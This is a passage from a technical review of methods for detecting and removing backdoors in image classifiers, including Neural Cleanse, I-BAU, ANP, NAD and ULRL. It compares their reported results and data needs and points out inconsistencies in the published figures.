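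x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

For each label t, the search looks for the mask and pattern that minimise this quantity over the clean images:

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ·|m|

The first term is small when the stamped images get label t. |m| is the sum of the mask's values, so the second term is smaller for smaller patches. Neural Cleanse adjusts λ during the search so that more than 99% of the images still get label t.

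The search returns a patch for every label, whether or not the model has a backdoor. To decide if one is suspiciously small, Neural Cleanse takes the median patch size and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical distance from that median. Each label then gets an anomaly index:

|size − median| / (1.4826 · MAD)

Suppose the patches for a CIFAR-10 model have sizes 14, 62, 70, 74, 78, 82, 86, 90, 95 and 100, and the smallest is for the aeroplane label. The median is 80 and the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 10, so the aeroplane label has an anomaly index of 66 / (1.4826 × 10), or about 4.5. The next smallest patch has an index of 1.2. Neural Cleanse flags labels with an unusually small patch and an index above 2, so it flags only the aeroplane label.

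Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. Four had been trained on poisoned data to respond to a white square, as in BadNets. The other two were face recognition models with a Trojan backdoor, for which the attacker designs a trigger to excite chosen neurons and then retrains the model. All six had an anomaly index above 3, while the matching clean models stayed below 2. The search also wrongly flagged 23 of 1,283 labels in one face model and one of 2,622 in another.

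The recovered patches were in the same place as the BadNets squares but somewhat smaller. For the Trojan triggers, the recovered patches were in a different place and 6 to 11 times smaller than the originals. To unlearn a patch, Wang and colleagues took 10% of the original training images, stamped the patch on a fifth of these images without changing their labels and trained the model on them all for one epoch. They then measured attack success with the attacker's original trigger.

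| Model | Attack success before | After training with the recovered patch | After training on clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 99.90% | 0.57% | 93.37% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 97.40% | 0.14% | 95.69% |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 97.20% | 6.70% | 95.10% |
| Faces (PubFig) | 97.03% | 6.09% | 93.30% |
| Faces, Trojan square | 99.90% | 3.70% | 10.91% |
| Faces, Trojan watermark | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

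The largest loss of clean accuracy was 3.6 points, on traffic signs. The last column shows that unlearning depended on the stamped images for the four BadNets models, while clean images alone worked nearly as well for the Trojan models. Wang and colleagues suggest that a Trojan backdoor depends on a few specially tuned neurons, which further training easily disturbs.

A tenth of the training data is a lot of clean data for someone who has only downloaded a model. It came to about 3,500 traffic signs and 37,600 YouTube faces, and for PubFig the researchers used all 5,850 training images. They report that the amount of data made little difference, but in later tests the method failed with very little data. In *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran Neural Cleanse on a CIFAR-10 model with a Trojan watermark. Attack success afterwards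 was 6.0% with 5,000 clean images, 6.5% with 2,500, 25.7% with 500 and 99.9% with 100. With 100 images, clean accuracy hardly changed, so the search probably flagged no label and left nothing to unlearn. With so few images, the search may find a small patch for every label that fools only those images, so the real target no longer stands out.

### When the target label does not stand out

A large trigger can also keep the outlier test from flagging the target label. On traffic signs of 32 by 32 pixels, the anomaly index fell below the threshold once the white square was larger than 14 by 14, or 19% of the picture. The test also failed when more than 8 of the 43 labels had their own backdoor, because small patches were no longer unusual. The search still recovered the right triggers, and unlearning a patch for every label reduced average attack success to 2.83% even when all 43 had a backdoor.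 A cautious defender could therefore skip the outlier test and unlearn a patch for every label. In the two face models, unlearning patches for the wrongly flagged labels lowered accuracy by less than one point.

Removing several triggers for the same label can require repeated searches, because each search returns only one patch. Wang and colleagues planted nine white squares in different positions, and three rounds of searching and unlearning brought the attack success rate for all nine below 5%.

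Later work also found weaknesses in the search. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that the search can settle on a poor solution and miss even a simple patch. On CIFAR-10, it can also return a patch resembling a real aeroplane for an unpoisoned class. Such a patch works because it contains the features the model properly uses to recognise aeroplanes. In *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022), the highest index for a backdoored CIFAR-10 model was 0.81, lower than the clean model's 1.32.

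### BaEraser and a distribution of triggers

Many different patterns can set off the same backdoor, but Neural Cleanse unlearns only one at a time. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense with Machine Unlearning*, introduced BaEraser, which recovers a whole distribution of patterns. For each label t, it trains several generators, small networks that turn random noise into patterns. Generator Gᵢ has a threshold εᵢ between 0 and 1 and minimises:

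max(0, εᵢ − p(t | x + Gᵢ)) − η·Hᵢ

The first term is zero once the model assigns label t to the altered images with probability at least εᵢ. Hᵢ estimates how varied the generator's patterns are, so the second term rewards the generator for finding different patterns. BaEraser keeps only patterns that work on a large enough share of a batch of images, which excludes noise that causes a misclassification on just one image.

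The second stage stamps these patterns on clean images, gives them the target label and minimises:

α·[L(clean) − L(stamped)] + β·Σ ωₖ·|θₖ − θ₀,ₖ|

The bracket combines descent on clean images with ascent on stamped ones, much like NegGrad+. The penalty keeps each weight θₖ near its old value θ₀,ₖ, with a strength ωₖ equal to the size of the clean loss's gradient with respect to that weight. In the toy classifier, ωₖ is zero for the patch weight c, so ascent can lower c freely, while the penalty restrains the weights that clean images need. But the gradients on clean images may be small at first even for useful weights, so the penalty becomes strong mainly after accuracy has begun to fall.

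Liu and colleagues state in their abstract that BaEraser lowers the success of three attacks by 99% on average over four datasets, but their results don't support this figure. They tested BadNets, TrojanNN and IMC, which combines a backdoor with adversarial noise, each with three trigger sizes. The table gives the averages over these nine cases.

| Dataset | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
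|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.74% | 0.87% | 98.76% | 98.01% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.72% | 1.22% | 99.13% | 98.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.26% | 8.18% | 83.92% | 74.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.17% | 7.68% | 54.78% | 48.28% |

The rate fell by an average of 95.0 points, or 95.5% of its original value. A reduction of about 99% is accurate only for the two easiest datasets, which contain small greyscale images of digits and clothes. The paper's introduction gives 98%, with accuracy losses under 5%. Accuracy fell by 4.3 points on average, but by 9.2 on CIFAR-10.

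The balance between α and β sets a steep trade-off between removing the backdoor and keeping clean accuracy. Against TrojanNN on CIFAR-10, the weakest penalty cut attack success to 4.36% but lowered clean accuracy by 21 points, while the strongest lowered clean accuracy by 8.5 points and left attack success at 30.39%. The loss doesn't use the true labels of the stamped images. Liu and colleagues show examples of predictions moving to the correct class within eight steps, but they don't report corrected accuracy.

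BaEraser's main tests used a clean set equal to 5% of the training data, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues varied the size of the set from 1% to 10% and found better results with more data. With 1%, or 500 images, they report a fall in attack success of "at most 98%", which is the best case, not the average.

### I-BAU as a minimax problem

Neural Cleanse and BaEraser recover triggers first and unlearn them afterwards. The model changes as it unlearns, so the recovered triggers may no longer be the ones that do most harm. I-BAU, the method that Zeng and colleagues proposed, searches again after every update. It treats the repair as a contest between the weights θ and a perturbation δ, which is a change added to the pixels:

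min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C of H(δ, θ) ]

H(δ, θ) = average of ℓ(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) over the clean images

I-BAU's inner step finds the perturbation within a size limit C that most harms the model's predictions. The outer step trains the model to give the true labels despite it. I-BAU adds the same perturbation to every image, as an attacker does with a fixed trigger, whereas ordinary adversarial training finds a separate one for each image.

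I-BAU's inner step doesn't need a target label, because it looks for a trigger that makes the model miss the true label, whatever the model predicts instead. This helps against an "all-to-all" attack, in which the trigger moves each class to the next one, so there is no single target label to find. On CIFAR-10, I-BAU cut the success rate of such an attack from 85.0% to 10.5%, but clean accuracy fell by six points. Neural Cleanse only reduced the attack's success rate to 82.9%.

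The two steps depend on each other, because the most harmful perturbation changes with the weights. Write δ(θ) for the perturbation that the inner step finds. Changing the weights then affects the loss directly, and also indirectly through δ:

∇H(δ(θ), θ) = ∇_θ H + (∂δ/∂θ)ᵀ ∇_δ H

If the inner step found a true maximum within the size limit, ∇_δ H would be zero and the indirect term would disappear. In practice the search stops early, so I-BAU keeps this term and estimates how δ responds to the weights from second derivatives of H:

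∂δ/∂θ = −(∇²_δδ H)⁻¹ ∇²_δθ H

The sum of the direct and indirect terms is the implicit hypergradient. The formula for ∂δ/∂θ is exact only where ∇_δ H is zero, and there the indirect term isn't needed. Elsewhere, I-BAU relies on the formula being a good enough approximation. Zeng and colleagues argue that similar optimisation methods tolerate errors in second derivatives. They also show that I-BAU was steadier over 20 runs than a simpler version that ignored the indirect term. But the simpler version also found δ in a different way, so this test doesn't isolate what the hypergradient contributes.

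One round of I-BAU starts with δ at zero. The defender takes several gradient steps on δ to raise the average loss on the clean images, keeping δ within the limit. An iterative solver then estimates the indirect term in about five steps, without computing the full matrix of second derivatives. The defender then updates the weights with one step against the hypergradient. One round was usually enough for a single target label, but seven triggers with seven different targets took more than 200 rounds on CIFAR-10.

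The defender has to choose the limit C without knowing the trigger's size. In tests on traffic signs, the defence worked well when C was larger than that size, and raising C further had little effect on clean accuracy. A high limit is therefore safer than a low one.

Zeng and colleagues gave I-BAU 5,000 clean images in their main tests. They then reduced this number for the Trojan watermark on CIFAR-10, where the backdoored model had a clean accuracy of 84.92% and an attack success rate of 99.96%.

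| Clean images | Clean accuracy after I-BAU | Attack success after I-BAU |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 83.58% | 3.42% |
| 2,500 | 82.21% | 6.96% |
| 500 | 80.07% | 5.20% |
| 100 | 76.90% | 4.00% |

Attack success stayed low, but clean accuracy fell by eight points with 100 images. Zeng and colleagues note that I-BAU finds the two Trojan triggers more easily than the rest, so the results may be worse for other triggers. They don't report results for a harder trigger with 100 images.

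### Warped, sample-specific and full-image triggers

All three methods search for a trigger that can be placed on or added to an image. Neural Cleanse also assumes the trigger is small, and I-BAU assumes the same change works on every image. Some attacks break these assumptions. WaNet warps the image slightly instead of adding anything, and the input-aware attack generates a different trigger for each image.

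In Zeng and colleagues' tests, Neural Cleanse did poorly against two triggers that cover the whole picture. Attack success remained at 34.0% for Blend, which mixes in a faint Hello Kitty picture, and at 46.9% for Smooth, a pattern designed to leave no trace in the picture's frequencies. I-BAU did better, even against attacks that don't fit its formula.

| Trigger on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after I-BAU | Attack success before | Attack success after I-BAU |
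|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 84.94% | 83.35% | 98.28% | 12.30% |
| Blend | 84.82% | 82.30% | 99.78% | 12.96% |
| Smooth | 85.34% | 83.46% | 99.24% | 18.30% |
| WaNet | 94.36% | 92.86% | 99.62% | 10.80% |
| Input-aware | 87.28% | 86.46% | 99.20% | 9.58% |
| Replacement of the whole picture | 83.82% | 82.12% | 100% | 0.00% |

These results are encouraging but call for some caution. Zeng and colleagues count an attack success rate of about 10% as random guessing, which is well above the rate for a clean model. For the first three rows, they stopped I-BAU when its clean accuracy had fallen to about the level of the best competing defence, a reference a real defender wouldn't have. For WaNet, they removed the size limit and used a much smaller learning rate than in the main tests. In the last row, the attacker always substitutes the same picture, so the rate is based on a single input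 and can only be 0% or 100%.

Zeng and colleagues leave open why an added perturbation should work against a warp. The backdoor may respond to more than the exact trigger, in which case training against any strong perturbation would weaken it. In the FT-SAM tests, I-BAU lost more clean accuracy against LF, another full-image trigger, than in any row of the table above. Liu and colleagues tested BaEraser only on patches and added noise, so their results don't show whether it works on warps.

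*LoRA as Oracle* (2026) treats compact and image-wide triggers differently. For a compact trigger, the method recovers a mask and pattern as Neural Cleanse does, then trains a small adapter added to the weights on stamped images with true labels, leaving the original weights unchanged. For image-wide triggers it uses clean images alone, on the argument that these triggers share many features with ordinary pictures, so clean training also disturbs the backdoor. But the image-wide Blended attack still worked against most of the defences in *BackdoorBench*, so shared features alone don't guarantee removal.

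### Methods from 2025 and 2026

TBAR, the method in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025), first makes the backdoor stronger. The defender trains the backdoored model further on triggered images with the target label, then subtracts the resulting change in the weights from the original model:

θ_clean = θ_b − α·(θ_b+t − θ_b)

Here θ_b is the backdoored model and θ_b+t is the same model after the extra training. In the toy classifier, the extra training raises c, so subtracting the change lowers it. The extra training also raises the shared term b, so a large α would harm ordinary predictions. The defender chooses α with a small validation set.

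The tests used CLIP, a large model that matches pictures with text, and 2,000 images with the true trigger. Attack success fell from above 91% to below 2% in all nine combinations of three datasets and three triggers, including WaNet. Clean accuracy fell by 1.1 to 3.8 points. The weight change also worked on models trained on other datasets with the same trigger, so a defender may not need images from the model's own training task. When the trigger is unknown, TBAR uses a recovered one instead, and the paper reports that this method keeps more than 90% of clean accuracy.

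*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) trains the model to produce the same output and similar internal features with and without the trigger. Other loss terms preserve accuracy on clean images and keep the weights near their old values. An image of a horse must therefore get the same answer with the trigger as without it, which gradient ascent doesn't ensure. The method needs a clean dataset and a distribution of triggers to sample from, so someone must first identify or recover the right kind of trigger.

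Training on a recovered trigger can also fail to remove the backdoor. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) searched backdoored models for alternative triggers and trained the models on them with true labels. On CIFAR-10, these triggers still worked more than 95% of the time afterwards for BadNets, WaNet and Blend. For the input-aware attack, their success rate fell to near-random levels on CIFAR-10 but stayed high on CIFAR-100. The paper proposes that the backdoor occupies a whole range of directions in the model's features, so unlearning one trigger leaves the others. That would explain why new triggers appear, but not why the triggers used in training still worked. Neural Cleanse had much better results with a similar training step, so how the defender finds the trigger probably matters a great deal.

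BI-BAU, a successor to I-BAU, tries to improve that search. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026; not the team behind FT-SAM) argue that a useful perturbation must resemble the backdoor's features but preserve the picture's main content. If a perturbation makes a horse look like a real aeroplane, training the model to answer "horse" teaches it something false about aeroplanes. The aeroplane-shaped patches in *Pick your Poison* would have this effect.

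BI-BAU treats the trigger as a hidden quantity and alternates between estimating it from the current model and updating the model to resist it. Like I-BAU, it needs a small set of clean data. Its basic form perturbs only images outside the target class, so it requires knowing that class, but an extended version does not. Zhu and colleagues report near-complete removal across a wide range of attacks, including those whose features overlap heavily with ordinary ones. They consider earlier trigger searches especially weak against these overlapping attacks.

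## Finding and changing the neurons that carry the backdoor

A defender with a few clean images can also look for the backdoor inside the network, without reconstructing a trigger. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called the bias, then passes on the result, usually replacing negative values with zero. If the trigger works through a small group of neurons, removing or retraining that group should disable the backdoor and do little harm elsewhere. But these neurons hardly respond to clean images, which are all the defender has.

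### Fine-tuning and Fine-Pruning

Being inactive on clean images also protects backdoor neurons from fine-tuning. If a neuron outputs zero on every clean image, those images produce no gradient for the weights leading into or out of it, as with the patch weight in the toy classifier. Real backdoor neurons are rarely completely inactive, so large enough fine-tuning steps can disrupt the backdoor, but they also disrupt ordinary features.

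In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) measured the trade-off between removing a backdoor and keeping clean accuracy for six backdoors in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Before repair, clean accuracy averaged 94.0% and attack success 97.6%. Fine-tuning on 500 clean images with a step size of 0.01 reduced average attack success to 12.4% and lowered clean accuracy by 3.5 points, but one of the backdoors, Blend, still succeeded 47.2% of the time. With a step size of 0.02, average attack success fell to 3.0%, but clean accuracy dropped 7.0 points from its original level.

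**Fine-Pruning**, a method from 2018, is based on the idea that neurons that are inactive on clean images may carry the backdoor. The defender runs clean images through the network and removes the least active neurons in the last convolutional layer, where each neuron is a small filter that slides across the image. Pruning stops when accuracy on a clean validation set clearly drops, and the defender then fine-tunes the remaining network. In Wu and Wang's tests with 500 images, Fine-Pruning kept more clean accuracy than fine-tuning alone, but attack success averaged 21.3%.

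Fine-Pruning did much worse in a network with few neurons in its last convolutional layer. In *Neural Attention Distillation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) tried six attacks on such a network and gave each defence 5% of the training data as clean images. Attack success averaged 67.0% after Fine-Pruning and 37.4% after fine-tuning. Li, Lyu and colleagues suspect that the same neurons served both the backdoor and the ordinary task. That would explain why pruning didn't help, but not why Fine-Pruning left more of the backdoor than fine-tuning did.

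Li and colleagues also suggest that fine-tuning removed as much as it did because black edges in the training pictures may have looked enough like the black-and-white BadNets trigger for the model to unlearn it. The edges appeared because their training shifted the pictures at random and filled the gap with black.

### Adversarial Neuron Pruning

Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) makes silent neurons reveal themselves by disturbing their weights. In the usual case, a neuron with weights w, bias b and inputs x has the output max(0, w·x + b). ANP multiplies the weights and the bias by factors close to one:

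max(0, (1 + δ)·w·x + (1 + ξ)·b), with δ and ξ between −ε and ε

It chooses δ and ξ for all the neurons together to maximise the loss on clean images. Suppose a backdoor neuron has a bias of −2.1 and a clean image gives w·x = 2.0. The sum is −0.1, so the neuron does not fire. With ε = 0.4, the disturbance can raise the sum to 1.4 × 2.0 − 0.6 × 2.1 = 1.54. The neuron then fires without the trigger and pushes the model towards the target label.

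Wu and Wang found this pattern in whole networks. Under the same limit ε, backdoored models made more errors than a clean one, and most of those errors were the target label. Poisoning also makes the target class larger. In the BadNets training set, false labels gave it 7,250 images and left each other class with 4,750. To check whether this imbalance was the cause, Wu and Wang trained a clean model on data with the same imbalance, and it was about as robust as the ordinary clean model.

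To decide which neurons to remove, ANP gives each one a mask m between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights, then solves:

minimise α·L(masked model) + (1 − α)·max L(masked and disturbed model)

L is the loss on clean images, and the maximum is over δ and ξ. The first term protects accuracy, while the second lowers the masks of neurons that cause errors when disturbed. Wu and Wang set α to 0.2 and ε to 0.4, ran 2,000 rounds, removed every neuron with a mask below 0.2 and did no fine-tuning. A ResNet-18 has 4,810 neurons but 11 million weights, so ANP has far fewer numbers to estimate from the clean images.

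The table gives averages over the six attacks, with attack success first and clean accuracy second. The fine-tuning column uses the smaller step size.

| Clean images | Fine-tuning | Fine-Pruning | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.1% / 87.1% | 2.2% / 86.7% | 1.9% / 93.5% |
| 500 | 12.4% / 90.5% | 21.3% / 92.0% | 1.2% / 92.5% |
| 50 | 43.6% / 88.9% | 34.2% / 90.4% | 2.1% / 87.5% |

Attack success after ANP barely depended on the number of images, but with 50 images ANP lost 6.5 points of clean accuracy. Wu and Wang report an average attack success of 5.7% for Blend with 50 images, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points over five runs, so some runs must have gone considerably worse. This contradicts their statement that attack success always stayed below 5% with that many images.

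Later results were less consistent. Min, Pham and Sun (2024), in *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples*, ran ANP with 500 clean images against 12 attacks on CIFAR-10. It cut the attack success rate below 6% for ten of them but left it at 99.9% for Blind, an attack that alters the loss calculation during training. On Tiny ImageNet, four of nine backdoors still worked more than 75% of the time. Min and colleagues judged ANP's thresholds partly by attack success. For defenders who can't measure that, Wu and Wang suggest planting a known backdoor such as BadNets in a test model and using that model to tune the settings. In their tests, settings chosen this way also worked against Blend, another attack.

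### Neural Attention Distillation

In Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), which doesn't pick out individual neurons, the defender fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored model on the clean images and keeps this copy fixed as a teacher. The defender then trains the original model, the student, on the same images to give the right labels and to respond to the same parts of each picture as the teacher.

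NAD measures where a layer responds with an attention map. If Fᵢ is the grid of outputs that neuron i produces across the picture, the map adds up the squares over all the neurons in the layer:

A = Σᵢ Fᵢ²

In a model with the BadNets backdoor, these maps are brightest at the patch. The student minimises:

ℓ + β·Σ ‖A_T/‖A_T‖ − A_S/‖A_S‖‖

Here ℓ is the ordinary loss, A_T and A_S are the teacher's and student's maps, and the sum runs over three depths in the network. Each map is divided by its length, so the sum compares only the maps' shapes. A larger β removes more of the backdoor, but at β = 50,000 the student lost more than half its clean accuracy.

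With 5% of the training data, NAD reduced average attack success from 99.0% to 7.2% and clean accuracy from 83.5% to 80.8%. Attack success remained highest for the Trojan attack, at 19.6%. With 1% of the data, attack success averaged 35.9%. Li and colleagues set β separately for each attack, which a defender facing an unknown attack can't do. They recommend raising β until clean accuracy falls to the lowest acceptable level.

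Oddly, the student ends up cleaner than its teacher; fine-tuning alone left attack success at 37.4%. Li and colleagues argue that the map combines all the neurons in a layer, so backdoor neurons receive some gradient even when clean images don't activate them. But the derivative of F² is 2F, which is zero when F is zero, so the extra gradient can reach only neurons that clean images activate at least a little.

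A teacher that never had the backdoor also works, but if the teacher is inaccurate, the student loses accuracy too. Li and colleagues trained such a teacher from scratch on 5% of CIFAR-10, and it reached only 61.2% accuracy. The BadNets attack's success rate on the student fell to 4.6%, but the student's accuracy on clean data fell from 85.7% to 74.5%.

Hsieh and colleagues' 2024 paper on activation-guided editing reported a more serious form of this problem. Their backdoored CIFAR-10 model had a clean accuracy of 70.5%, which NAD lowered to 53.0% with 5,000 clean images and 32.1% with 500. Fine-tuning alone on 500 images or fewer lowered it to 10%, no better than guessing, so NAD's fine-tuned teacher was probably useless. They fine-tuned the model the same way they had first trained it. Wu and Wang's fine-tuned models kept 88.9% accuracy with only 50 images, so the training settings probably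 matter more here than the number of images.

Attention Relation Graph Distillation, a successor to NAD, also makes the student match how the teacher's attention maps relate to one another. *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tests it against six attacks and reports attack success up to 94.85% lower than with NAD and clean accuracy up to 3.23% higher.

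### Unlearning the clean task, then relearning it

ULRL, the method that Min and colleagues proposed, locates the backdoor by making the model forget its ordinary task. It examines only the final layer, which has one neuron for each label, so on CIFAR-10 it chooses among ten neurons. The defender needs a small clean set and follows these steps:

1. Save all the model's weights.
2. Run gradient ascent on the clean set, changing every layer, until accuracy on that set falls below 20%.
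3. For each final-layer neuron i, list the absolute changes Δwᵢ in its weights and compute median(|Δwᵢ − median(Δw)|), where the inner median is over the whole layer.
4. Flag every neuron whose score is above a threshold τ, which was 3.5 in the worked example.
5. Restore the saved weights, which undoes the forgetting.
6. Give each flagged neuron new random weights between −s and s, where s = √(2/n) and n is its number of inputs, and set its bias to zero.
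7. Train the whole model on the clean set for 20 epochs with the objective below.

minimise L(clean) + α·Σ cos(wᵢ, wᵢ,old)

The sum covers the flagged neurons. The cosine is 1 if a neuron's new weights point in the same direction as its old ones, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The second term therefore stops the neuron from returning to its old state. The threshold of 3.5 and the scores in the paper's example look like standardised values, similar to Neural Cleanse's anomaly index, although the published formula in step 3 has no such scaling.

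In the example, a CIFAR-10 model has a Blended backdoor with "aeroplane" as its target label. Two epochs of ascent lowered accuracy on the clean set from 98.8% to 46.6%, and the ascent stopped soon afterwards. The aeroplane neuron scored 23.20 and the frog neuron 12.43, so ULRL reset both, 1,026 parameters in total. Attack success fell from 99.9% to 28.1% after three epochs of relearning. After eight epochs, it was 0.49% and clean accuracy was 90.4%.

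Forgetting clean images could expose the target label for the following reason. Let φ(x) be the features that reach the final layer and pₖ the probability that the model gives label k. One ascent step on an image adds this to the weights wₖ:

η·(pₖ − 1)·φ(x) if k is the true label

η·pₖ·φ(x) if it is not

The weights for the true label fall, and the most probable wrong label gains the most. That label becomes more probable, so it gains even more at the next step. In a backdoored model, the target label probably starts with an advantage, because changes in earlier layers can activate the backdoor without the trigger. Min and colleagues similarly argue, in words, that strengthening the backdoor is an easy way to get clean images wrong.

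The best evidence for this comes from Wu and Wang, whose disturbed models mostly misclassified clean images as the target label. The evidence from ULRL is weaker. Min and colleagues report that the neurons with large changes belong to the target class and the "victim" classes. But most of their attacks use one target for images from any other class, so every class is either a target or a victim, and any neuron would fit that description. They also tested only backdoored models, and ascent on a clean model could also favour one label. Comparing ULRL with resetting randomly chosen neurons would show how much the search contributes.

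Feature Shift Tuning, a 2023 method, resets the entire final layer. In Min and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, it affected average clean accuracy about as much as ULRL did. On CIFAR-100 it lowered accuracy by 18.7 points, while ULRL's average rose slightly. This is some indirect evidence that keeping most of the layer matters when the model must relearn many labels from few images, though the two methods also used different training settings.

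Min and colleagues gave ULRL 1% of each training set. The table shows averages for a ResNet-18 variant, and the last column excludes the Blind attack.

| Dataset | Attack success before | Attack success after | Change in clean accuracy | Change without Blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.18% | 1.23% | +0.66 | −0.09 |
| GTSRB | 94.85% | 2.54% | +5.18 | −0.98 |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.98% | 0.00% | +2.26 | −0.93 |
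| Tiny ImageNet | 93.19% | 0.00% | +4.57 | −1.68 |

The paper reports an average accuracy gain of 2.99 points over all four datasets, but the gain comes entirely from the Blind models. The Blind model for Tiny ImageNet started with a clean accuracy of 2.04%, so almost any further training would have improved it. Without the four Blind models, ULRL lowered accuracy slightly, by 0.85 points on average.

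The rates of exactly 0.00% are suspicious. After repair, the CIFAR-100 models averaged 66% accuracy. If their errors were spread evenly, about 34 of the 9,900 triggered test images would get the target label by accident, yet none did for any of the eight attacks. The repaired models may never predict that label. ULRL resets the target neuron and, on CIFAR-100, has only about five clean images of that class to relearn it from. Losing the class would lower clean accuracy by at most one point, too little to notice in the average.

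ULRL was less effective on a second network, VGG19-BN. On CIFAR-10, attack success after ULRL averaged 12.7%, but it was 36.9% for SSBA, which gives each image its own faint trigger. Min and colleagues also varied the size of the clean set from 50 to 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. ULRL worked best with 500 to 1,000. With 50 or 100, it didn't remove the more complex backdoors, including WaNet and SSBA, and Min and colleagues suspect that this is too few images to find the right neuron. With 2,500 or more, the results began to fluctuate.

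Two related methods also use forgetting to find the neurons that carry the backdoor. Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (2023) makes the model forget clean images, tries to recover its accuracy by adjusting whole filters, and prunes filters according to the result. In Min and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, attack success after this defence was 6.6% on average, but clean accuracy fell by 9.6 points. TSBD (2024) relies on weight changes during unlearning. Xu and colleagues traced its accuracy gains partly to training settings.

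### Activation-guided editing

The method of Hsieh and colleagues edits the later half of the network in one pass, with no gradients. The defender runs the clean set through the model, averages each layer's activations over the images and converts them to standard scores z, which have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 within the layer. Each weight θ then becomes:

θ ← θ·(1 − 0.5·z)

A weight with an average activation (z = 0) stays the same, one with z = 2 becomes zero, and one with z = −1 grows by half. When a layer's activations and weights have different shapes, the method resizes the activations to match the weights, so the factor that scales a weight can come from a different neuron.

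If the defender knows the trigger, they add it to the images, so the edit weakens the parts of the network that respond strongly to it. If they don't know the trigger, they use clean images and also let the network update the running averages that some layers use to rescale their inputs. The edit then weakens the parts that respond most to clean images and strengthens those that respond least, which is the reverse of Fine-Pruning. It isn't obvious why this should remove a backdoor, and Hsieh and colleagues leave the explanation to future work.

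The table shows results for individual classes on CIFAR-10, with 512 images and "bird" as the target label. The defender repairs the model with a short round of fine-tuning on the same images, and adds a round on triggered copies if they know the trigger.

| Model | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on real birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 94.5% | 70.5% | 61.4% |
| Edited, trigger known | 0.0% | 65.5% | 0.0% |
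| Edited and repaired, trigger known | 9.8% | 59.9% | 42.1% |
| Edited, trigger unknown | 0.3% | 59.2% | 0.1% |
| Edited and repaired, trigger unknown | 23.1% | 61.8% | 55.0% |

The edit removes the backdoor, but the edited models also almost never recognise birds, the target class. Repair restores most of their ability to recognise birds, along with some of the backdoor. On VGG16 with an unknown trigger, attack success rose from 0.0% after the edit to 92.2% after the repair. In that case, the edit had evidently only suppressed the target label without breaking its link to the trigger.

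This also qualifies the claim that four clean images are enough. With four images and an unknown trigger, attack success fell to 0.9%, but the model recognised no birds. In a separate test of repair, the model still couldn't recognise birds with 5 or 50 images. With 500, accuracy on birds recovered to 45.3%, but attack success was 24.7%. Using 5,000 images gave the best balance, with 51.1% accuracy on birds, 10.8% attack success and 62.1% clean accuracy. A defender who wants to keep the target class therefore needs about as much data as for other fine-tuning methods.

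The damage can help identify the attacker's target. When Hsieh and colleagues edited ten models, each with a different CIFAR-10 class as the target, the class with an unusual drop in accuracy was the target 80% of the time. Using a threshold on the size of the drop, they correctly classified 67% of backdoored models and 80% of clean ones.

### When the backdoor shares neurons with ordinary features

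Pruning works best when some neurons respond only to the trigger. Wu and Wang showed this with a small network for handwritten digits. Removing two neurons from its convolutional layers cut attack success from 99.99% to 0.43% and left clean accuracy at 99.04%. When they pruned only the fully connected layer that follows, removing 150 of 512 neurons left attack success at 4.42% and clean accuracy at 92.48%. They suggest that early layers detect a simple patch. The later layer probably combines the patch signal with the features of digits, so pruning there removes both.

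Searching harder for sensitive neurons doesn't necessarily separate backdoor neurons from ordinary ones. With its usual single search step, ANP removed 233 neurons from a model with the Blend backdoor and left attack success at 0.46%. With ten steps, it found a more harmful disturbance and removed 296 neurons, but attack success was 31.34%. According to Wu and Wang, a strong enough disturbance makes many ordinary neurons sensitive too, so the backdoor neurons are harder to identify.

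Retraining can in principle change one part of a shared neuron and keep the rest. Suppose the toy classifier's aeroplane neuron has weight 3 for real aeroplanes and 4 for the patch. Fine-tuning on clean images leaves the patch weight at 4. ULRL resets both weights to nearly zero, and training on clean images then restores the aeroplane weight to about 3. With the patch weight at zero, the cosine between the new and old weights is 0.6. Lowering the patch weight to −4 reduces the cosine to −0.28. The second term in the objective therefore pushes the patch weight below zero, and the clean images don't counteract this because they don't contain the patch.

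But this works only if the patch still has a separate weight in the final layer. Earlier layers may already give patched horses the features of aeroplanes, which is probably the problem with EU-k. In that case, relearning aeroplanes restores the backdoor unless it also changes those layers enough.

In a semantic backdoor, the trigger is an ordinary feature of the image, not an added pattern. Min and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model to label green cars as frogs. The model needs to recognise both green things and cars, so there may be no neuron that can be removed without harm. The backdoor still worked 60% of the time after ANP and never worked after ULRL. However, every attack success rate they report for this backdoor is a multiple of 20%, which suggests they tested it on very few images, perhaps only five.

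## Data requirements compared across methods

ANP removed most of the backdoors with 50 clean images in Wu and Wang's tests, while Neural Cleanse failed with 100 in Zeng and colleagues' test. These results don't show which method needs less data, because the two teams used different attacks and models. A fair comparison would test several methods on the same backdoored models and vary only the data.

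### Five methods given only clean images

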